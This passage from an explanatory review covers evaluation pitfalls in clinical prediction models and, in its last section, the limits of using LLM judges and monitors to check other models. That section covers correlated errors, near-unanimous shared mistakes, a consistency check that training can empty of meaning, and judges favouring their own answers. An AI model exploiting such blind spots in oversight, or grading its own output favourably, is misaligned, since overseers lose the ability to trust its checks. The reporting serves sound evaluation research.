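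Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the model's second version without showing clinicians its scores. Over 198,494 visits, its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, so alerts probably don't explain the high performance in the other study. The AUROC was 0.85 and 0.94 under two other standard definitions.

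Dutta and colleagues also repeated the check for label leakage. Excluding predictions made after clinicians ordered cultures or antibiotics did not lower the Sepsis-3 result, but there were few such predictions to exclude because they had defined the start of sepsis as the first culture or antibiotics. The first lactate order was a more informative cutoff because it is not part of that definition. When they kept only predictions made before it, the AUROC fell to 0.75. A measure of precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients, so leakage may not explain the whole fall.

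Most alerts can be wrong even when the AUROC is high. Wong and colleagues set the threshold so that the second version caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, and between 74 and 87 per cent of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they assessed every prediction separately.

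The recorded start of sepsis may also be later than when a doctor would act. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert five hours before that point would count as an early warning, but it would come two hours after these clinicians, on average, recommended starting treatment.

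### Predicting which genetic variants cause disease

Everyone carries thousands of genetic variants that change a single building block of a protein. Most are harmless, and laboratories use software to help identify those that cause disease. Developers often train and test this software on ClinVar, a public database of variants that laboratories and experts have classified.

*Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* explains two types of circularity that Grimm and colleagues described in 2015 in tests of variant pathogenicity predictors. In type 1, the same variant appears in both the training and test data. In type 2, the training and test variants differ but come from the same genes.

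Type 2 is harder to notice because every test variant is new to the software. Suppose the training data contain 50 genes with only harmful variants and 50 with only harmless ones. A program that learns only which gene belongs to which group will classify every new variant from these genes correctly, as long as the pattern holds. In a gene where half of the variants are harmful, it will be right only half the time. Grimm and colleagues therefore compared results on "pure" genes, which have only one kind of variant in the data, with results on mixed genes. *From conservation scores to language models* describes another remedy, which is to group similar proteins and keep each group entirely in either the training data or the test data.

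Type 1 circularity can mislead a laboratory that is choosing between predictors. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms*, it raised the scores of all seven predictors tested and changed their ranking. It is also sometimes impossible to rule out. *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, which compares predictors for an inherited heart disease, could not fully check several leading ones because their training data were not public. Some of the training variants came from a database whose licence prevented the developers from disclosing them.

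Testing on variants classified after a predictor's release avoids type 1 circularity. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* used this approach to check REVEL, a popular predictor. But newer classifications may depend on the predictors, because widely used clinical guidelines count agreement among predictors as evidence about a variant. Suppose a predictor is right about 80 per cent of variants, and its score determines the classification of one variant in five. It will match all of those classifications and 80 per cent of the rest, so its measured accuracy will be 84 per cent. The guidelines also include other evidence, such as whether a variant runs in families with the disease, which limits the effect.

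Agreement among predictors may also be weaker evidence than it seems. REVEL combines the results of other predictors, including 13 of the 25 in that comparison. If REVEL agrees with one of those 13, the laboratory may be counting some of the same evidence twice.

Laboratory experiments called functional assays provide a check from outside this loop. Researchers make a protein with the variant, often in living cells, and measure whether it still works. Neither a predictor's score nor a classification error in ClinVar can affect that measurement. *Variant effect prediction tools assessed using independent, functional assay-based datasets* tested predictors this way, but noted that suitable assays exist for only a minority of proteins and are often too expensive for routine use. Assays can also be wrong about whether a variant causes disease, because a damaged protein doesn't always do so. They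 remain an independent check only if developers don't train their predictors on the same results.

### AI-written notes in medical records

Hospitals increasingly use AI to draft the records that later serve as reference standards. One large US medical group produced more than 2.5 million notes within a year of adopting software that listens to appointments and writes them up, according to *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*.

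Suppose software drafts reports on 100 X-rays that show a collapsed lung, and it misses 20 of them. Radiologists correct ten of the misses and sign the other reports unchanged, so the final reports record 90 collapsed lungs. If developers then test the same software against those reports, its own drafts will be part of the reference standard, as in the shunt study. The software will find 80 of the 90 recorded cases, for a measured sensitivity of 89 per cent instead of the true 80.

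Training on such reports could make the software worse. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, simulated an extreme case using 9,781 real chest X-rays. They trained a model to write reports, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those reports, and so on for four generations. The number of different words in the reports fell from 8,186 to 94. The share of reports that stated there were no acute findings when the X-ray showed serious disease rose from 13.3 to 40.3 per cent.

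In a related experiment with clinical notes, the models became more confident about AI-written text but got about 45 times worse at predicting real notes, on a standard measure. A hospital that tested each new model on AI-written records could therefore have concluded that the models were improving.

Some of the findings are hard to interpret. The paper by He and colleagues reports that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82 to 30 per cent, but also that the final model identified a collapsed lung in 95 per cent of X-rays while classifying 95 per cent as normal. The software that counted the diagnoses may have treated "no collapsed lung" as a positive finding. The simulation is also a worst case, because the later models trained only on AI-written reports that no doctor had corrected. Mixing in real reports reduced the damage, as it did in earlier research on model collapse.

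AI-written errors can spread without retraining, because other models read the same records. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, took the records of 300 hospital patients and had a model add a possible diagnosis that the record did not otherwise mention. A second model then summarised each patient's stay. The added diagnosis appeared in 25 per cent of the summaries when it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16 per cent when it was not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5 to 31 per cent. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

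The summaries almost always described the diagnosis as possible, not confirmed, but even that could affect care. A doctor reviewed 24 cases and judged that the added diagnosis was unsupported in 14. It appeared in the summary in seven of those, and the doctor thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or changes in treatment. These numbers are small, and the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so the study does not show how often this happens in hospitals. It does show how a summary can repeat an unsupported diagnosis from a note, which a later reader might take as confirmation of the note.

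*Clinical Model Autophagy*, a theoretical paper, calls for controls that track which parts of a record came from AI. Developers could then leave those parts out of training and test data. An "AI-assisted" label would not be enough, because it would apply both to a report that a radiologist had checked against the X-ray and to one the radiologist had signed without reading.

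## What happens when clinicians act on a prediction and the outcome is used to grade it?

When people act on a prediction, they can change the predicted outcome. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this "performative prediction" in 2020.

Clinicians who act on a prediction can change the outcome used to grade it, making the prediction look either wrong or right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives an example of each. Staff who are warned that a patient will soon be back in hospital may arrange extra care, which keeps the patient at home and makes the warning look wrong. This is called a self-defeating prediction. A prediction can also be self-fulfilling, as when doctors withdraw treatment because a patient is forecast to die, and the patient then dies.

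### A useful model and a harmful one

Suppose software predicts that 200 patients each have a 50 per cent risk of deteriorating, and this is correct under the hospital's usual care. Nurses respond by treating these patients early, which prevents 80 of the 100 expected cases. Only 20 of the 200 patients, or 10 per cent, now deteriorate, so the software seems to have exaggerated their risk fivefold.

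Suppose a model predicts deaths among 1,000 patients who would all normally receive a burdensome but effective treatment. It estimates a 60 per cent risk of death for 200 of them and a 20 per cent risk for the rest, and both figures are correct as long as everyone gets the treatment. Doctors decide that treatment is futile for the high-risk patients and stop treating them. As a result, 180 people in that group die instead of 120.

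| | Predicted rate, high-risk group | Observed rate, high-risk group | AUROC | Total events |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early warning, before use | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 140 |
| Early warning, in use | 50% | 10% | 0.57 | 60 |
| Death forecast, before use | 60% | 60% | 0.66 | 280 |
| Death forecast, in use | 60% | 90% | 0.75 | 340 |

AUROC fell sharply for the model that prevented 80 emergencies and rose for the one that led to 60 extra deaths. Calibration suffers in both cases, but the usual repair, retraining the model on recent outcomes, would make things worse. The early-warning software would then predict only a 10 per cent risk for its high-risk patients, and nurses might stop treating them. The death forecast would rise to 90 per cent, and doctors would feel surer that treatment was futile.

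Real records rarely show which effect is occurring. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center for just over four years. In the last year, readmissions may have begun to fall below the number predicted. They point out that care could have improved or the model could have become less accurate.

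### When a harmful model keeps its accuracy

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when a model can harm patients without losing accuracy. They start with an imaginary hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients it would help, and they die sooner. The difference in survival between the two groups grows, so the model's AUROC stays good.

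The formal version is deliberately simple. Patients differ in one binary feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and treatment and outcome are also binary. Before doctors have the model, they treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The mix of patients stays the same. The researchers call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if one group's outcomes get worse.

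Suppose a model sorts patients into two groups by prognosis. The hospital used to treat everyone, and the treatment helps both groups, but doctors now withhold it from the group with the poorer prognosis. Under these assumptions, the model is always both harmful and self-fulfilling, however accurate it was before doctors began using it.

The proof depends on only one group's treatment changing. Patients with a good prognosis are still treated, so their survival stays the same. Patients with a poor prognosis lose a treatment that helped them, so fewer survive. This widens the survival gap between the groups, so a score that separates the groups becomes better at separating survivors from non-survivors.

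The same reasoning shows what a change in AUROC means in other situations:

| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

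So AUROC alone cannot show whether a model helps. In numerical experiments, some models were harmful even when treatment effects were not extreme, and the AUROC of some of these harmful models rose by more than 0.1.

Real hospitals are more complicated, because doctors usually treat some patients and not others before any model is in use, and models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. They offer the table to look for past harm, not to approve new models.

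They also prove that if an unchanged model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, using it made no difference to outcomes. Among patients with the same predicted risk, the outcome rate must be the same as before, so either doctors didn't change those patients' treatment or the change had no effect. A hospital that treats stable calibration as proof of success may therefore have a model that does nothing for its patients.

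This conclusion is less certain for models with many features. Suppose a model gives two types of patient the same 30 per cent risk of death, and the new treatment policy prevents ten deaths among one type and causes ten among the other. The overall death rate is still 30 per cent, so the model stays calibrated even though its use changed the outcome for 20 patients. A calibrated model can also be useful for purposes other than treatment, such as planning how many beds a ward needs.

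### Retraining on altered outcomes

In an influential early study, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated what happens when hospitals keep retraining their models. The study appeared as *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022) and then in a journal as *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023). They used records from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. For a chosen share of the patients whom a model had correctly flagged, they changed the recorded outcome, as if the warning had prevented a death or a kidney injury. They then trained new models on the altered records, setting each model's threshold to catch 90 per cent of cases.

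The simulations covered three situations. In one, a hospital retrains a model that predicts death. In another, it uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds a new model to predict death, which often follows kidney injury. In the third, it uses both models at once. The table lists some of the larger losses. It also gives the share of correct warnings that prevented the outcome or, in the last two rows, the share that staff acted on.

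| Situation | Share of correct warnings | Measure | Without any effect | With it |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Retraining the death model once | 5% | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| New death model after a kidney model | 50% | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Both at once: kidney model | 75% | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Both at once: death model | 75% | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The published abstract reports relative losses, so its 39% loss of specificity is a fall from 0.44 to 0.27, or 17 percentage points. This is still a large effect, given that using the model prevented only one in 20 of the deaths it correctly predicted.

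Part of the apparent loss in performance may come from the simulation's set-up. The simulation also assumed that staff would neglect some patients with low scores, so that 1 per cent of those correctly predicted to survive died instead. A model then has to flag many more people to catch 90 per cent of deaths, because some occur among patients who appear safe. However, Vaid and colleagues report that retraining harmed performance even with little or no neglect. They also left the altered outcomes in the records when they measured performance, so some of the apparent loss may reflect prevented deaths.

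The losses with two models at once come largely from how the simulation counted predictions. Once staff had acted on one model's prediction, the other model's prediction for that patient was counted as invalid, because the patient's condition might have changed. That possibility is a good reason to make a new prediction after each change in treatment, but the simulation doesn't measure how wrong the old predictions would have been.

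Giving the new model data on which patients had received an intervention helped only partly, as did leaving those patients out. Girish Nadkarni, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* that the lesson was to maintain predictive models carefully, not to regard them as unreliable.

In a later study, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining a model every six months raised its average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893 over six simulated years. This result is compatible with the earlier warning if nobody acted on the admission predictions, because the model then learns only from real changes in patients and practice. When the outcomes also reflect the model's influence, retraining on them can mean "updating away useful signals", as Davis and colleagues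 put it.

### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Scotland's health service has faced this problem at national scale. Its SPARRA score estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can use it to decide who needs extra care. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, built from the records of about 4.8 million people between 2013 and 2018. Doctors were using version 3 for most of that time.

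Suppose people with a certain lung disease have a 40 per cent risk of an emergency admission under ordinary care. Version 3 of a model predicts this risk, so their doctors see them more often, and the risk falls to 25 per cent. Version 4 is trained on the resulting records and predicts 25 per cent. If version 4 simply replaced version 3, doctors might decide that these patients no longer needed extra appointments, and the risk would return to 40 per cent.

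Liley and colleagues proposed showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. In this example, they would still see 40 per cent. This slightly worsens the AUROC and calibration, but it avoids telling doctors that a patient is safe when the risk fell because of care that the old score prompted. However, it also keeps some outdated estimates. If a new drug had caused the fall to 25 per cent, doctors would still see 40 per cent and might give appointments to people who no longer needed them.

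Version 4 had an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.781 for version 3. That comparison may favour version 4, because any admission that doctors prevented by acting on version 3's score counts as a false alarm for version 3. Nobody can tell by how much, because there are no recent records of Scottish patients whose doctors had no access to the score.

### A stable model need not be a good one

One might hope that repeated retraining would eventually settle on a good model. Perdomo and colleagues studied when it settles, and separated that question from whether the result is the best available. If D(θ) stands for the data that arise when people use model θ, their two definitions are:

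- θ is performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on D(θ).
- θ is performatively optimal if its error on D(θ) is the lowest that any model achieves on the data its own use produces.

Retraining a stable model produces the same model. Even a disastrous model can be stable. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model predicts a 9 per cent chance for a stem-cell transplant patient with severe lung failure, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of this, the retrained model predicts a 0 per cent chance for such patients.

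Suppose ECMO has improved, and 30 per cent of these patients would now survive with it and none without it. A model that predicts 0 per cent survival is perfectly calibrated, because nobody gets ECMO and everybody dies. It is also stable, since retraining on those outcomes would give 0 per cent again. A model that predicts 30 per cent would also be calibrated and stable, because everybody would get ECMO and 30 per cent would survive.

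The model that predicts 0 per cent also has the lower prediction error. Its average squared error is zero, because all the patients die when none are treated. The other model's is 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3²), because nobody can say which 30 patients will live. The model that predicts 0 per cent is therefore performatively optimal as well as stable, though "optimal" here refers only to how well it predicts outcomes.

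*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) similarly concludes from simulations that a model that maximises accuracy may prescribe too much or too little care. In the simulations, changing the rule for acting on the predictions steered outcomes towards a chosen result. Someone has to choose that result on grounds other than accuracy.

### Coma after cardiac arrest

The hardest case is a patient who is still in a coma after doctors have restarted the heart. Doctors and family must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it because recovery seems unlikely, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. This is the same selective labels problem that lenders have when they reject a borrower and never learn whether the loan would have been repaid.

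Suppose doctors withdraw life support from 60 patients who a model predicts will die, and 15 of them would otherwise have recovered. All 60 die, so the model appears to have been right every time instead of 75 per cent of the time. A model trained on those records would largely learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients from one American medical centre. It treated the outcome as known for 1,068, of whom 726 recovered consciousness and left hospital alive. The outcome was missing for the other 1,429. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them, and the other 562 had suffered organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could see whether the brain would recover.

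For each missing outcome, three to five experts read a summary of the case and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and survived to discharge if life support had continued. Most of their ratings were 1 per cent or lower. The researchers trained some models only on known outcomes, and others partly on the experts' estimates, with extra weight given to known poor outcomes. They then tested the models on the two groups of patients separately. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

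| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, missing outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The AUROCs are almost identical, but the models' predictions would lead to very different advice for a family. The model trained on known outcomes predicted far higher chances of recovery than the experts did for patients whose outcomes were missing. The model that followed the experts most closely predicted far too low a chance of recovery for patients who did recover. Assigning every patient with a known outcome that group's overall 68 per cent chance of recovery would have given a Brier score of about 0.22, better than either model that used expert estimates.

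The experts may well be closer than the models to the truth about the missing outcomes. Doctors tend to withdraw life support from patients with worse signs, and the models' inputs left out some important signs, such as recordings of brain activity. But the experts' estimates are still beliefs about an event that never took place, and Shen and colleagues do not treat them as ground truth. The experts may also share a bias from years of seeing patients die after other doctors withdrew treatment, in which case their estimates would repeat the self-fulfilling prophecy rather than test it.

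A small error in the experts' estimates could matter a great deal. If they gave all 867 patients in the withdrawal group a 1 per cent chance of recovery, but the true chance was 10 per cent, they would expect about nine recoveries when about 87 patients would have recovered. A model that matched the experts perfectly would make the same error. The experts also gave their estimates as broad ranges, such as "5 to 10 per cent", which the researchers had to convert into single numbers.

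### What each remedy costs

Researchers have proposed four main ways to separate a model's accuracy from its influence:

| Remedy | What it assumes | Ethical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Record how staff responded | The record is complete and shows what staff would have done anyway | Little direct risk to patients, but closer monitoring of staff |
| Model the outcome without treatment | Similar patients received different care, for reasons found in the records | Patients bear the consequences if the assumption is wrong |
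| Hold back some predictions | Chance decides whose are hidden, and staff cannot guess them | Some patients miss a useful warning |
| Run a randomised trial | The groups are comparable and do not influence each other | One group gets the worse option until the trial ends |

Recording how clinicians respond to predictions takes fewer resources than the other methods and makes them easier to use. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) recommends recording separately whether staff used the model, what they decided, and which treatment the patient received. A doctor may see a warning and order a drug that the patient never gets. But even a perfect record only identifies the patients whose care changed, not the outcomes they would otherwise have had. Excluding these patients removes many of the sickest from the data.

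Statistical models can estimate what would have happened to treated patients without the treatment by using data from similar patients who did not get it. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this approach, ideally with data from randomised trials. With ordinary records, it fails under the same conditions as the corrections for selective labels, which are when doctors base treatment on something unrecorded or a hospital treats everyone above a certain score.

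Hiding some predictions from clinicians provides a comparison group of untreated patients. If the hospital in the early-warning example hid the score for a random tenth of its patients, about 20 high-risk patients would go without early treatment, and about ten would deteriorate instead of two. Even with those eight extra emergencies, the hospital would get only a rough estimate of the true risk, with a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Before launch, a hospital can avoid this harm by running the model without showing clinicians its scores.

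Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, consider two ways to evaluate a model on untreated patients. A hospital could pause the intervention that the predictions trigger, but it might have to send a whole team home. Researchers could instead reuse the control group of a trial. Simply averaging in the AUROC from the treated group can lead them to choose the wrong model, because it penalises models that give high scores to the patients whom treatment helps most. Chen and colleagues correct for this by reweighting the treated patients according to their estimated risk without treatment and their estimated benefit from it. This gets more information from each trial, but it depends on good estimates of both.

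A trial can also test whether to use a model at all. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly choosing which caregivers have access to it, then comparing their patients' outcomes. In the death-forecast example, such a trial would find about 340 deaths per 1,000 patients with the model and 280 without it, a harm that could not be seen from the higher AUROC. But trials are expensive and can take so long that the model is out of date when the results arrive. They are easiest to justify when nobody knows whether the model helps, which is often the case even when the model is accurate.

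It would be indefensible to withdraw life support from coma patients at random. A trial that randomly assigns which doctors see a model's forecast may be acceptable, provided that all patients otherwise receive normal care. Comparing the two groups could show whether seeing the forecast leads to more deaths, but not which of the patients who died would have woken up.

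## Can one AI model check another?

Hospital trials and expert reviews are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use one AI model to check another. LLM judges grade answers on benchmarks, filter training data, supply the rewards that other models learn from, and monitor systems in use. Such a check is useful only if the judge is usually right where the other model is wrong. It looks independent whether or not it meets that condition, because no data has to pass between the two models.

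### How often two checkers accept the same false claim

Suppose two models each label the same set of false claims as true or false. Call the shares that they wrongly accept p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both accept the same false claim:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

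The first term is how often both models would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second is the covariance, which is how much more often they are wrong together than independence would predict. It equals the correlation between their errors multiplied by both standard deviations, where the standard deviation for a model that errs with probability p is √(p(1 − p)).

If one model accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent, the formula becomes 0.005 + 0.065ρ. Out of 1,000 false claims, the better model accepts 50. The other model exposes some of these errors by disagreeing:

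| Correlation between errors | Both accept | Only the better model accepts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 0 |

The last row shows the maximum, because the two models cannot share more errors than the better one makes. Each model's accuracy is the same in all three rows, yet false agreement ranges from 0.5 to 5 per cent. Measuring each model's accuracy separately therefore doesn't show how well one will catch the other's mistakes.

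### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If they chose at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

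Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

Comparing shared errors with random choice is a weak test, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the count of shared errors, since two models that correctly answer a question with a wrong key count as making the same error. Shared training is therefore only one possible cause of the overlap. But whatever the cause, a judge that picks the same wrong answer as the model it is grading will mark that answer correct.

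A judge model distorts scores when it grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60, including five that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks the other 55 as correct, along with nine wrong answers that match its own, for a score of 64. A stronger model is right on 90, including 13 that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks the other 77 as correct, along with four wrong answers that match its own, for a score of 81. The stronger model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 17, and a copy of the judge would score 100, more than either model.

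Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real models. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Evaluators often use a panel of models as judges so that one model's mistakes matter less. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each judge had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

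The errors of any two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. Setting the earlier formula for averaging correlated sensors, σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent votes, gives the effective number of votes:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The judges were wrong on about 32 per cent of pairs on average. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been right on about 29 pairs and all nine wrong on fewer than one. Instead, all nine were right on 290 and all nine wrong on 51. On 29 of those 51 they all gave the same wrong answer, so 29 of their 319 unanimous verdicts (9 per cent) were wrong.

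Ambiguous sentences don't explain most of this. Even on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel's effective number of votes was only 2.67. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of pairs. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel. But the average judge scored only about 68 per cent, so a panel is still a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't have the human labels needed to identify the best judge.

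Judges with very different designs can share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges with Jev, a much cheaper model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. On the errors Jev made with most confidence, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if errors were independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge saved money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the overlap may come from the human labels. On most rating scales, Jev and the LLM judges all gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed unwritten conventions.

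### Choosing a different model

One precaution is to choose a checker from a different family of models. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 models from five families on claims from five datasets. They took each model's verdicts from its text output and from probes, simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

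The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two checkers each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept 4 per cent. A correlation of 0.36 raises this joint rate to 9.8 per cent, and one of 0.26 raises it to 8.2 per cent. If the checker from the other family is slightly less accurate and accepts 23 per cent of false claims, the joint rate rises from 8.2 to 9.0 per cent. A second checker that accepts only 10 per cent would lower the joint rate to 6.3 per cent, even with a correlation of 0.36.

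Probes also produced less false agreement than text output (9.1 per cent, down from 13.3), almost entirely because they made fewer errors. False agreement between individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so a developer would learn more from testing a particular pair than from knowing which companies made the models.

These models judged short, fixed claims. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, studied reviews of longer work and found more benefit from a second model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and scripts for talks), then planted five errors in each. In a fresh session, the same model found 56 of the 150 errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found, so together they found 85, or 57 per cent. Two fresh sessions of Claude found 64 between them, or 43 per cent.

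A second model clearly helped here, but perhaps because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, not because it was a different model. On the 29 pieces for which every session worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, but the difference was not statistically significant. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The two reviewers in the mixed pair also tended to miss the same errors, since independent reviewers with the same success rates would have found about 96 together.

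The figures are also rough. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, and the main comparison uses the first run. Software matched the comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

### The consistency floor

All these measurements require someone to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues also propose a method, called the consistency floor, that detects some shared errors without labels. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, even if nobody knows which.

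Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. An evaluator can detect these contradictions without knowing which claim is true, and can conclude that the models agree on a false claim in at least 6 per cent of pairs. In the other four, both models reject the true claim. Their answers are consistent, so the evaluator can't distinguish them from agreement on the truth. The 6 per cent minimum therefore understates the actual rate of 10 per cent.

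In tests on models' text output, adjusted for a tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for between 30 and 78 per cent of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. The unlabelled answers also give an upper limit, which is the share of pairs where both models accept the same claim. This limit is usually too high to be useful because it includes all the pairs that both models get right. Narrowing the range, or estimating accuracy from agreement, requires assumptions about how the models' errors overlap.

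A low floor does not show that two models share few errors, because developers can train a model to answer such pairs consistently. Its floor will then approach zero however many errors it shares with another model. The two claims in a pair also must not both be true, or two models that correctly accepted them would seem to share an error.

### Judges that favour their own answers

LLM judges also tend to favour their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. This is hard to measure because, as *Play Favorites* (2025) warns, a judge may score its own answers higher than others' when they are in fact better, so comparing those scores can suggest bias where there is none. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares the judge's scores for its own answers with more trusted "gold" judgments. For example, if a judge gives its own answers 9 out of 10 and a rival's 7, and the gold scores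 are 8.5 and 7, only half a point of the judge's two-point lead is favouritism.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, separated bias from quality by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising American doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. The researchers compared the rank that each answer got from its own author with the average rank from the other seven judges. On average, judges placed their own answers 1.22 places higher. Three of the eight show why a simple count of wins would be misleading:

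| Judge | How often it ranked its own answer above a rival's | Places above the other judges' ranking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them highest. Qwen 3.8 27B usually ranked its own answers near the bottom, though still slightly higher than the other judges did.

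Showing the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on a sample of 200 questions, so hiding names is not a remedy. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study doesn't show which judges' rankings were closer to expert opinion. The other seven judges could also share a bias.

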